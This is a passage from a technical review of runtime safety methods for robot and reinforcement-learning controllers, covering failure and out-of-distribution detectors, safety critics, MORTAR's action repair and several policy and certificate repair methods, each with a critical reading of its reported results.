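|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0 | 19 | 54 | 64 |
| SAFE, feed-forward network | 0 | 8 | 41 | 77 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 11 | 37 | 59 | 72 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0 | 34 | 62 | 72 |

Every detector had caught less than 40% of the failures by the halfway point, and all missed at least 23% altogether. Some of these failures may not have begun until late in the episode, so an early warning may not always have been possible. Average detection times can hide missed failures because they usually include only the failures that a detector caught. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) warns that a detector can achieve a low detection time by flagging very few runs or by flagging every run immediately.

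On a real robot, the progress probe's AUROC for individual time steps ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans are hard to detect because they take up little of the image and can result from normal movements. A robot can also spill beans while staying on schedule. But when the researchers left the pouring task out of the training data, its score rose to 0.84. With only ten failed runs per task, neither pouring score is reliable.

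Results from different papers are also difficult to compare. For example, two papers tested SAFE's feed-forward version on OpenVLA in LIBERO-10. On new tasks, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 77.5%, while Ma and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.545 for whole runs, barely better than chance. The difference in metrics cannot explain such a large gap. Ma and colleagues trained on 90 runs from three tasks, which may have been too few.

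### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Out-of-distribution detectors check whether the current data resemble data from normal operation, so they need no examples of failure. They do not try to predict violations. Of the recent studies, those on out-of-distribution detection most often test controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

One approach compares states or short stretches of a run with a summary of normal data. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) use only two statistics, the average over an episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. They report about 5 percentage points more accuracy than strong alternatives, with about 600 times less computation. Another approach trains a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and flags large prediction errors. It can detect faults in which each state looks normal but the system no longer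 responds to actions as it should.

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors in *OOD-RL-Bench* on a simulated moon lander with nine artificial faults. For sensor noise, sensor dropouts and scrambled readings, the best detector for each fault had an AUROC of at least 0.998. Sensor readings that arrived a few steps late were much harder to detect (best AUROC 0.697), because an old reading is still plausible. The hardest fault to detect changed the lander's response to only one of its four actions (best AUROC 0.636).

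Mittag and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing detectors, which compares scores from before and after a fault begins. Detector scores tend to drift during a normal episode, so if a fault begins a third of the way through, a detector can appear to find it when its scores have only drifted. When they instead compared each score with the score at the same time step in a matching run without the fault, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54.

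A larger study by the same three researchers, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tested 15 detectors in six environments, with ten policies in each. Under the usual test, eight of the 15 detected "faults" in runs that had none. The study's new detector, ACTI, learns to predict each transition both forwards and backwards in time and scores the difference. It had the highest average AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for the best earlier method. But a simpler version that predicted only forwards did about as well and raised alarms sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend that one.

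The 0.958 figure covers only the four faults that the experimenters could control in all six environments, and it excludes both of the hardest faults from the moon lander. At a threshold that caught 95% of the faulty steps, ACTI also flagged 12.8% of the normal ones. In a control loop that runs 60 times a second, this rate would produce nearly eight false flags every second, so an operator would need a stricter threshold and would miss more faults.

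*Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) uses conformal calibration to guarantee a detection rate, which calibration on successful runs cannot do. But the guarantee applies to detecting unfamiliar transitions, which are not necessarily unsafe.

A warehouse robot that meets a new floor colour is in an unfamiliar state but may be perfectly safe, while a familiar state can be dangerous. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a highway episode in which the car moves to the right-hand lane, accelerates and hits a slower vehicle ahead. Cars often catch up with slower vehicles in that task, so an out-of-distribution detector would be unlikely to flag it. SMARLA's predicted probability of a violation passed 50% before the crash because its training data included similar episodes that ended badly.

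Tests on robot arms gave similar results. Park and colleagues included several detectors that measure distance from known data. One of them, based on the Mahalanobis distance, had a balanced accuracy of 67.0% for OpenVLA on familiar tasks but only 51.3% on new tasks, where successful runs are also unfamiliar.

SMARLA is weak at handling abstract states that never occurred in training. When an episode reaches one, SMARLA can either stop the controller or ignore the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such states because their tests contained only a few. A change in the environment could produce many more, and SMARLA's random forest would then estimate the probability of a violation from only the remaining familiar states.

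An out-of-distribution detector could help the cart with worn brakes. When the policy orders full braking at 2 m/s², the cart should slow from 6 to 5 m/s in half a second. If the worn brakes provide only 1.8 m/s², it slows to 5.1 m/s. A detector that predicts transitions could flag this difference even though 5.1 m/s is an ordinary speed. But it cannot detect the fault until the cart brakes, and by then there may be too little distance left to stop.

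## Learned models that both judge and correct an action

A detector that scores the policy's proposed action can usually score other actions too. If the proposal scores badly, the safety component can use the same model to look for a better one. It can draw more candidates from the policy, call a second policy trained to improve the score, or follow the model's gradient, which shows how the score changes when the action changes slightly. These methods do not require a hand-written model of the environment, but they do not prove that the resulting action is safe.

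### Training a safety critic

The most common model of this kind is a safety critic. FAITH's critic estimates the worst future harm, but many others estimate the chance of a violation. Let $c_t$ be 1 if state $s_t$ violates the specification and 0 otherwise, and suppose that a violation ends the episode. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the risk as

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

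Unless a violation has already happened, the current risk is the discounted average risk one step later. For each recorded transition, training uses this rule and the network's current estimates to compute a target, then moves the predicted risk towards it. Over many rounds, the value of 1 at a crash raises the estimated risk of the actions that led to it. This method follows *Learning to be Safe* (2020), whose critic kept the fall rate during learning to 1% in one simulated environment.

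With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 1$, $Q$ is the probability that a violation ever happens. With a smaller value, a violation that is certain to happen in $n$ steps has a risk of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^n$. At 0.8, a certain crash five steps away has a risk of 0.33, and one six steps away has a risk of 0.26. A threshold of 0.3 would flag the first but not the second, so the discount and the threshold together determine how far ahead the critic can detect a violation. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compared critics on a system that moves much like the cart. A critic trained this way identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

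This critic estimates the risk if the controller keeps following its current policy, whereas a probabilistic shield computes the risk that remains if the controller acts as safely as possible from now on. The critic can therefore flag a harmless action because the policy tends to act dangerously afterwards, and its estimates go out of date when the policy changes.

### Rejecting risky samples

A critic's estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely occur in its data, and an estimate that is too low lets a dangerous action through. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to err upwards. They add a term to the usual training error:

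$$\alpha\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \text{data}}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)]\Bigr).$$

Minimising this term raises the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers them for recorded actions. Where the policy's actions match the recorded ones, the two effects cancel, so the estimates rise mainly for unfamiliar actions. According to the racing article, this makes the critic cautious on average but not for every state and action, so a particular dangerous action can still receive a low estimate.

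The policy in this method is random, so repeated draws give different actions. If the estimated risk of the first action is above a threshold, the safety component draws again, up to 100 times, and executes the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, even if that risk is still above the threshold. However, it can only choose among actions that the policy might have proposed. If a driving policy puts nearly all its probability on accelerating, 100 draws may not include full braking.

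Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including a robot arm that pushes a block without toppling it and a four-legged robot that must not fall. The method reduced catastrophic failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while achieving similar or better rewards. The critic also guided policy training, so rejecting samples does not account for the whole reduction.

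Failures continued even when the permitted probability of failure was zero, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also assume that the agent learns about danger only from a signal that marks a failure, so it has to fail a few times before the critic can learn anything. They prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but one of its terms is multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The bound can then exceed 1, which would make it uninformative.

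### Handing over to a learned recovery policy

Recovery RL uses two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximize reward, while the recovery policy is trained to choose the actions with the lowest risk according to the critic. When the estimated risk of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is a form of replacement, because the recovery action depends only on the state, although Thananjeyan and colleagues compare it to projection. It resembles a handover to a backup controller, except that both the backup and the test that triggers it are learned from data.

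Thananjeyan and colleagues first collect violations on purpose, so that the method does not learn about danger only from accidental ones. In the navigation tasks, for example, they steer the agent towards the nearest obstacle. These data train the critic and the recovery policy before the agent starts its task. The method did much worse without this preparation in a task where a robot arm has to pull out one block without toppling the others. The standard set contained 20,000 transitions, but 1,000 were enough for good performance.

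If the recovery policy overrides an action while the task policy is still learning, the training data can record either the proposed action or the executed one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed one. Thananjeyan and colleagues record the proposed action for the task policy, as if the recovery policy were part of the environment. If the executed action is recorded instead, the task policy may keep proposing the same unsafe action, because it is never trained on what follows from proposing it. In their block task, the agent rarely succeeded when the task policy was trained on the executed actions.

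The experiments compared Recovery RL with five other safe learning methods in six simulated tasks. Every method that used a critic had the same one, prepared the same way, so the comparison isolates how each method used it. The measure was the number of successes during training plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that steered around obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times as high, but with only three runs per method.

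This ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the number of violations when violations are rare. With 100 successes, it is 20.2 after four violations and 10.1 after nine, so a doubling may reflect only five fewer violations. It also measures performance during learning, and a controller that has finished training might benefit less.

The quality of the recovery policy also mattered. One version learned its actions directly from the critic, and another planned ahead with a learned model of the robot's dynamics. In the two block tasks, only the planning version clearly beat the earlier methods, perhaps because planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already active when a violation occurred, so the critic had detected the danger but the repair failed or began too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging because the system could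 call a human supervisor instead, although a person would need even earlier warning.

### Finding the action to blame

A learned model can also be as simple as a list of past mistakes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, store every state-action pair that led to a catastrophe and mask that action whenever the state recurs. Unlike shields that engineers compute from a model, this one starts empty, so it cannot prevent the first accident, but no agent that uses the list can repeat a recorded mistake.

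Shperberg and colleagues tested the list in a grid world where tiles sometimes contain lava. Their agent was the only one to converge reliably to the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Two versions of a risk-averse method made fewer mistakes, but only because they learned to stand almost still. When ten agents shared one list, they reached the best policy about ten times faster than agents with separate lists. The test favours a list because its designers deliberately made it impossible to generalise from one lava tile to another.

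In this experiment, the environment also tells the agent immediately which action was catastrophic. This is rarely clear in real accidents. Suppose a state $s_1$ leads to $s_2$, then $s_3$, then a crash, whatever the controller does. Blocking the last action would not prevent the crash, because the mistake was to enter $s_1$. Shperberg and colleagues suggest finding that mistake by running a simulator backwards, or by asking experts, as aviation investigators do. The list also requires discrete states and few enough mistakes to store. Replacing it with a network could allow generalisation to new states, but the network might then allow an old mistake again.

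In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each step of a recorded run by whether the robot falls within the next $H$ steps, which avoids blaming a single action. A fall soon after a step counts more in training than a distant one, because its link to that step is more certain. Five networks learn to predict the labels, and the critic relies on the most pessimistic predictions.

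The correction uses the critic's gradient. Let $g$ be the gradient of the safety score with respect to the action, and let $b$ be the level that a barrier-style condition requires of $g^\top a$. The executed action is

$$a^{\text{exec}} = a + \frac{\max\{0,\ b - g^\top a\}}{g^\top g + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; g.$$

This is nearly the formula that Dalal and colleagues use for their safety layer, but with a learned score in place of a single physical signal such as temperature. The new term contains $\sigma$, which measures how much the five networks disagree. More disagreement means a smaller correction, even though the networks disagree most in unfamiliar situations. But Ju and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000, so the term matters mainly when the gradient is close to zero, where it prevents the formula from producing an enormous change.

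A simulated four-legged robot trained on flat ground with the filter in place, and was then tested with faulty commands, sudden pushes and uneven terrain. It succeeded more often than a robot with no filter and one with a learned barrier function, especially when disturbances were frequent. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best, although the paper's list of settings gives 5. With a horizon of one step, the critic reacted too late. With 50 steps, it became too cautious, and the robot sometimes succeeded less often.

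Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an earlier fall detector for humanoid robots that labels steps by fixed cut-off times.

| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed violations (%) | 8.0 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 24.8 |
| False alarms (%) | 7.4 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Accuracy (%) | 61.6 | 62.0 | 58.0 | 54.8 |
| Warning before the fall (steps) | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

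The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. However, the figures are inconsistent, because error rates of 8.0% and 7.4% would imply an accuracy of at least 84%, not 61.6%. The rows therefore cannot all describe the same verdicts. The longer warning is the more useful result for action repair, because it gives the filter about 0.6 seconds instead of 0.24 to prevent a fall on flat ground.

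### The score that MORTAR predicts

A safety critic usually learns from a yes-or-no signal. MORTAR, Wang and colleagues' action repair method, instead predicts how well a run will meet a specification written in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. Its "always" operator requires a condition to hold throughout an interval, and its "eventually" operator requires the condition to hold at least once in the interval.

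Each formula also yields a number, its robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. If a distance $d$ must stay at or below a limit $c$, the robustness at one moment is the margin $c - d$. When two conditions must both hold, their combined robustness is the lower of the two. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin in the interval, and for "eventually" it is the largest. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specification* (2017) explains this by treating "always" as a chain of "and"s along the time axis and "eventually" as a chain of "or"s.

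In one of the tasks, a robot arm balances a ball on a tray. From second 1 to second 5, the ball must stay within 0.25 m of the centre. Suppose its distances from the centre at four moments are 0.08, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.15 m. The margins are 0.17, 0.07, 0.03 and 0.10, and the run's score is the smallest of these, 0.03. Under a stricter limit of 0.10 m, the same run scores −0.12.

The robustness of a run is known only after the run ends. MORTAR therefore trains a small network $M(s,a)$ to predict this robustness from the current state and action. If the prediction is below 0, MORTAR treats the action as unsafe and starts a repair.

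### Noisy runs and one label for every step

A good policy produces few failures to learn from, so Wang and colleagues added random noise to the actions during data collection. The noise lowered the success rate of one peg-insertion policy from 82% to 43% and that of one ball-catching policy from 97% to 54%. They recorded 5,000 runs of 300 steps for each task and policy. That is easy in a simulator, but on a real robot it would mean thousands of failures.

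Every step then receives the score of its whole run, so the harmless first steps of a failed run count as unsafe, as they do in SAFE's training data. Ju and colleagues avoid this with their limited horizon. The 1.5 million steps in each dataset share at most 5,000 different labels, and a single action usually has little effect on the score of a 300-step run. The network can therefore predict well from the state alone while learning little about the effect of the action. The noise also distorts the labels, because they reflect what happens when a noisy controller continues, while the controller in use has no added noise.

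### Repair in three gradient steps

When MORTAR flags an action $a$, it looks for a change $p$ that solves

$$\min_p\ \bigl(M(s,a+p) - \psi_{\max}\bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le M(s,a+p) \le \psi_{\max},\quad A_{\min} \le a+p \le A_{\max}.$$

The target $\psi_{\max}$ is the average score in the training data plus two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues use this target instead of maximising the score because they expect the safest action to neglect the task. The formula does not require the smallest change to the action, so the correction is not a projection.

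The limits $A_{\min}$ and $A_{\max}$ lie two standard deviations on either side of the average recorded action, or at the most extreme recorded actions if those are closer to the average. This keeps the search near the data, but it can exclude an emergency manoeuvre that the policy rarely used. If the cart's recorded accelerations averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s², MORTAR could brake at 1.6 m/s² at most, although the brakes can reach 2 m/s².

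Standard optimisers are too slow for this problem, so MORTAR uses the basic iterative method, which was devised to create adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. In its standard form, the method changes every component of the input by a fixed amount in the direction the gradient indicates. MORTAR takes at most three steps of 0.1 and stops early if the predicted score reaches the permitted range.

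Suppose an action has two components, the predicted score is −0.12, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). One step adds 0.1 to the first component and subtracts 0.1 from the second, which raises the predicted score by about 0.07. After two steps the score is about 0.02, and the search stops.

MORTAR then multiplies the change by a further factor to prevent abrupt movement, and executes the result without checking the score again. With a factor of 0.5, the predicted score in the example would drop back to −0.05. MORTAR also executes the result if the predicted score is still below 0 after three steps. In practice, it pushes the action towards a better score but does not enforce the constraint in the formula.

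### Results on five robot-arm tasks

Wang and colleagues tested MORTAR on a simulated Franka robot arm. For each of five tasks, they trained one policy with PPO and one with a related algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). The prediction models classified 83% to 94% of the test data correctly. Wang and colleagues do not report whether they split the data into training and test sets by run or by step. If they split it by step, steps with the same label from the same run would appear in both sets and make these accuracies too high.

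The test data also contained far more failures than a good policy produces, so a larger share of MORTAR's alarms would be false in normal use. Wang and colleagues do not report how often MORTAR changed an action.

The next table gives success rates in percent. "Layer" is the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which corrects actions using a linear prediction one step ahead. The strict specifications reduce the permitted distance, for example from 0.24 m to 0.06 m for reaching a point.

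| Task | PPO: original | PPO: layer | PPO: MORTAR | TRPO: original | TRPO: layer | TRPO: MORTAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reaching a point, strict | 66 | 60 | 69 | 71 | 21 | 73 |
| Stacking a cube | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 (99) | 99 | 100 |
| Stacking a cube, strict | 86 | 83 | 92 | 80 | 86 | 83 |
| Peg in hole | 82 | 74 | 86 | 92 | 94 | 98 |
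| Balancing a ball | 98 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 93 or 100 |
| Balancing a ball, strict | 21 | 20 | 29 | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Catching a ball | 100 | 70 | 100 | 97 | 60 | 99 |

The two figures for balancing a ball with TRPO come from different tables in the same article. According to the text, its method had the best result on every task under the standard specifications, which fits 100 but not 93, so 93 may be a misprint. The text also describes stacking a cube with TRPO as the only strict test in which the safety layer did better, but the layer was also one point ahead in balancing a ball with TRPO.

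Most of MORTAR's gains are small. The largest is 8 points, and many policies had little room to improve. Wang and colleagues average results over three random seeds and don't report the spread. Even with 300 episodes per figure, chance alone could easily explain a rise from 66% to 69%. The safety layer often made results worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its linear model. The test was also a poor fit for the layer, which Dalal and colleagues designed to keep a signal below a limit, not to bring a robot to a target.

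The strict tests are also flawed because Wang and colleagues trained the prediction models on scores for the standard specifications and left the threshold at 0. A run that brings the robot's finger only to within 0.20 m of the point scores 0.04 and passes, although the strict specification requires it to come within 0.06 m. A threshold of 0.18 would have matched the strict specification.

More fundamentally, these specifications mostly measure task success rather than harm. A run counts as "safe" if the robot reaches the point, stacks the cube or catches the ball. None of the formulas limits force or speed, or forbids a collision with a person. Keeping the ball on the tray is the closest to an ordinary safety requirement. The clearest gain there was an increase from 21% to 29% in the share of runs that met the requirement, so most runs still violated it.

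The speed is a stronger result. MORTAR added 1.3 milliseconds per step on average, for a total of 8.8, well within the 16.67 available at 60 steps a second. Nelder-Mead, a standard search method, took 28.1 milliseconds when allowed 100 iterations. It sometimes found better repairs, raising the success rate for strict cube stacking with TRPO to 90%, compared with 83% for MORTAR. But in the peg task with PPO, it reduced the success rate to 68%, below the 82% of the unrepaired policy. This suggests that the longer search, which used the same prediction model as MORTAR, exploited errors in the model. MORTAR's limit of three small steps may prevent this as well as save time.

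MORTAR needs only the controller's inputs and outputs, so it works with a policy whose weights are secret. However, a prediction model is valid only for the task and policy that produced its data, so engineers have to collect new runs if either changes. Wang and colleagues suggest a model that depends only on the physical system. They also expect better results from repairing several actions in a row. MORTAR cannot yet process camera images.

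### Computing the score from a predicted path

Later methods use a network to predict what the system will do, then calculate the robustness from the formula. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) applies this to a throttle. A calibrated model predicts a range for the next airspeed, and the shield calculates the worst robustness within that range. If some throttle settings keep the worst-case robustness positive, the shield applies the most permissive one. Otherwise, it applies the setting with the highest robustness. The calibration gives this method a probabilistic guarantee that MORTAR lacks, but the model predicts only one step ahead.

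*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) repairs a short sequence of actions. A learned dynamics model predicts the resulting path, and the controller changes the actions by following the gradient of the path's robustness, which measures how strongly the path satisfies a temporal logic formula. Because the formula is separate from the network, an engineer can add a safety constraint at deployment without training a new model to score it. The repair depends on the predicted path, so an error in the dynamics model can make an unsafe sequence look safe.

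## Repairing the policy instead of the action

Action repair leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy will propose the same unsafe action the next time the system reaches the same state. Supporters of policy repair treat constant overriding as a sign of a fault in the network. They change the policy until it rarely proposes an unsafe action, and some then remove the safety filter.

### The cost of constant overriding

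*Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) studied a driving policy with a predictive filter, which overrides the policy's action if it finds no safe plan that begins with that action.

Zhou and colleagues argue that frequent switching between the policy and the filter makes the motion uneven, slows the task and uses a lot of computing time. In their simulation, the policy took 0.0003 seconds per decision and the filter took 0.39 seconds on average. The car received a new command every 0.03 seconds, so this filter would have been about 13 times too slow for a real car.

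They also derive an upper bound on the loss of performance. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the original policy has the lowest possible expected cost. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the probability that the filter intervenes in at least $k$ steps of a run. Over a horizon of $H$ steps, the filter then raises the expected cost by at most

$$\epsilon_1 H + \epsilon_2 (H-1) + \epsilon_3\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

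Zhou and colleagues conclude that the extra cost can grow with the square of $H$, but the total cost of a run of this length can never exceed $H+1$. With $H = 100$ and $\epsilon_3 = 10\%$, the last term of their bound is already 495, while the highest possible cost is 101. The bound is therefore not very informative for policies that need many interventions, and the driving measurements are better evidence.

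### Training on the interventions

The simplest repair is to train the policy to imitate the filter. Zhou and colleagues run the policy with its filter, record every state and executed action, and fine-tune the policy to reproduce those actions. They repeat this until the filter no longer intervenes. The resulting policy also reproduces the filter's slow and jerky driving.

Their main method therefore adds a second goal, which is to stay close to the original policy $\pi_0$. It starts from the safe runs of the imitating policy $\pi'$ and measures the deviation

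$$J = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \lVert \pi'(s_t) - \pi_0(s_t) \rVert^2.$$

An optimiser then looks for small changes to the recorded states and actions that reduce $J$. The changed runs must satisfy a linear approximation of the system's dynamics and stay within the safety limits. The policy trains on these runs, the filter checks it again, and the cycle repeats until $J$ stops falling.

In the driving test, a car that had learned to hold 8 m/s in the middle of its lane drove onto a patch of ice in a roundabout. Under the original policy, the car slid out of the lane and stayed outside it.

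| | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no ice | 8.0 | 7.1 | 0.27 | 396 |
| Original policy, ice | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original policy with filter, ice | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Imitation of the filter, ice | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-change repair, ice | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

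The minimal-change policy returned to its lane without the filter and drove better than the original policy did with the filter. In a second test, a car had to reach a hilltop without exceeding a speed limit there. The original policy broke the limit and took 83.8 steps on average. The imitating policy took 89.3 steps and the minimal-change policy took 84.9, and both stayed within the limit.

Repair can also make previously safe behaviour unsafe. When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the imitating policy still steered inwards at that spot and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane, while the minimal-change policy stayed in the middle. However, the ice was in the same place during repair and testing, so the experiment does not show how either policy would handle ice elsewhere.

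Meeting the stopping rule is also weak evidence of safety. In the driving test, the filter had to stay inactive for only ten runs. By the formula in the first section, ten independent runs without an intervention are consistent with interventions in as many as 26% of runs.

Lu and colleagues (2025) address the damage directly in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*. Their algorithm, ISAR, searches for new weights by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and becomes less likely to accept harmful ones as the search proceeds. A barrier term protects the starting states from which the policy already succeeds, while the algorithm repairs as many of the others as it can. This is a stronger safeguard than keeping the new policy close to the old one, because even a small change to an action can cause a crash.

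### Finding failures and repairing certificates

Other methods differ mainly in where they get their examples of failure. *AutoRepair* (2023) searches for failing runs and fine-tunes the policy on them by supervised learning. Work from 2024 uses failures found by fuzz testing, which runs a system on many randomly altered inputs. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repairs the policy and a safety critic together, using cases where the policy breaks its specification. New failures may keep appearing, as with any retraining on failures.

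A collision also comes too late to be an ideal training example, since the mistake may lie many steps earlier. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) gets earlier examples from a certificate, a function that would prove the policy safe if it met certain conditions. The certificate is a barrier function represented by a neural network. The monitor flags a state if it is unsafe or if the barrier function breaks one of the conditions there, for instance because its value falls too fast. The method then trains both the policy and the barrier function on the flagged states.

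The method needs only a way to run the system, not equations for its dynamics. Yu and colleagues tested it on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, and adding the states flagged by the certificate raised it to 99.13%. A second monitor, which estimates the time left before a violation, did about as well with as few as 146 new training states.

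The remaining 0.87% still amounts to about one second in an unsafe state during a two-minute flight. The repaired certificate does not prove safety, because its condition on how fast the barrier may fall must hold in every relevant state, and it held 90.66% of the time, up from 45.38%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their repair has no guarantee and could in principle make a policy worse, though they saw no such case. They recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

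### Repair with a verifier in the loop

In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) make formal verification part of the repair. They object that most earlier methods work from individual runs and can check the result only after the repair. Their algorithm, ReachECO, repairs controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. Such a controller can still be trained by gradient descent, and the type they use converts exactly into a digital circuit of lookup tables.

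The repair works as follows:

1. Starting from a whole region of initial states, a verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach at each step and between steps.
2. If part of this set could lead to a violation, the algorithm tries other actions there and looks for one that is safe for the next step.
3. If it finds none, it goes back one step and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer.
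4. A constraint solver chooses one action per cell so that all the continuations found so far work together. It prefers actions close to the original ones.
5. The verifier starts again from the earliest step that the repair could have affected.

The cart from the first section shows why the search has to go backwards. If the policy keeps accelerating at 1 m/s², the cart hits the wall during the third step. Full braking from the second or third step only delays the crash to the fourth. The search therefore returns to the first step, where braking can still prevent the crash.

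ReachECO either returns a verified controller or reports that it could not find one. The verification covers a fixed number of steps, or all future time if the set of reachable states stops growing. Kresse and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finishes. It finds a repair whenever one exists among the actions it searches, provided the overestimated reachable sets do not make the repair appear unsafe and the solver has enough time.

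The first test was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit a slower one ahead. The "losing states" in the table are those from which a crash is unavoidable. Some methods received the exact set of these states in advance, while others received only the definition of a crash.

| Method | Known in advance | Verified | Time (s) | Behaviour changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | losing states | yes | 2 | 8.2 |
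| Fine-tuning, same controller type | losing states | yes | 25 | 96.9 |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary neural network | losing states | yes | 1,760 | 47.8 |
| ReachECO, full braking as the only alternative | crashes only | yes | 19 | 12.6 |
| STLGym, fine-tuning on a temporal logic score | crashes only | no | 47 | 41.4 |

ReachECO repaired all five controllers, and their mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. None of the controllers that STLGym repaired was safe in every test run. When the losing states are not known in advance, storing the ones ReachECO discovers helps. In a smaller version of the task, this cut the average time from 163 to 29 seconds.

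The second test simulated a spacecraft docking manoeuvre of more than 850 steps. ReachECO verified each of the three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes. Another had been safe in only 75.9% of test runs from the starting region, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

In a third task, steering a car between two obstacles, ReachECO may have made unnecessary repairs. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 runs, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, including some that the sampled runs almost never reached. These changes may have removed rare failures, or they may have been responses to false alarms, because the verifier overestimates where the car can go.

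ReachECO implements the repair as a small circuit that adds a correction in the changed cells and zero everywhere else. This prevents the side effects of fine-tuning, where one change to the weights can alter actions throughout the state space. Kresse and colleagues describe the repaired controller as close to a sparse shield compiled in advance, with no safety calculation or backup controller at run time.

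The guarantee still depends on the model, as it does for a shield. If the cart's brakes wear out, the stored corrections are too mild, and engineers have to repeat the verification. Kresse and colleagues have tested only systems with few state variables, far fewer than a controller that reads camera images has to handle. They also had to write parts of the reachability calculation separately for each task.

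### New obstacles after deployment

A verified controller can become unsafe when its surroundings change. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a machine that already has a policy and a valid certificate when a new, permanent obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and repair the policy and certificate only inside it.

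Their certificate $B$ uses the opposite sign from the barrier functions described earlier. It is at most zero in the starting states and positive in unsafe states, and each step must satisfy

$$B(s_{t+1}) \le \lambda B(s_t), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

A system that starts with $B \le 0$ therefore never reaches an unsafe state. The repair has three stages, and a later stage runs only if the earlier ones fail:

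- **Stage I** keeps the policy and changes only the last layer of the certificate network. The certificate then has the form $w^\top \phi(s)$, where the earlier layers supply the features $\phi(s)$. All its conditions are linear in the weights $w$, so a linear program can find them. The program checks a grid of states with a safety margin that covers the states in between.
- **Stage II** also changes the policy inside the box, using the remaining violations of the conditions as a training loss.
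- **Stage III** retrains both networks from scratch, but only inside the box.

A final check compares the two certificates at the edge of the box. Without this check, a machine could be safe under each certificate but lose the guarantee when it crosses from one to the other.

Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four small control tasks. The method repaired all 20 cases, while full retraining succeeded within two hours in only three. The published average speed-up of 17.3 times comes from those three cases, in which the method was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster than full retraining. With all five obstacles in place, the repaired policy's average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

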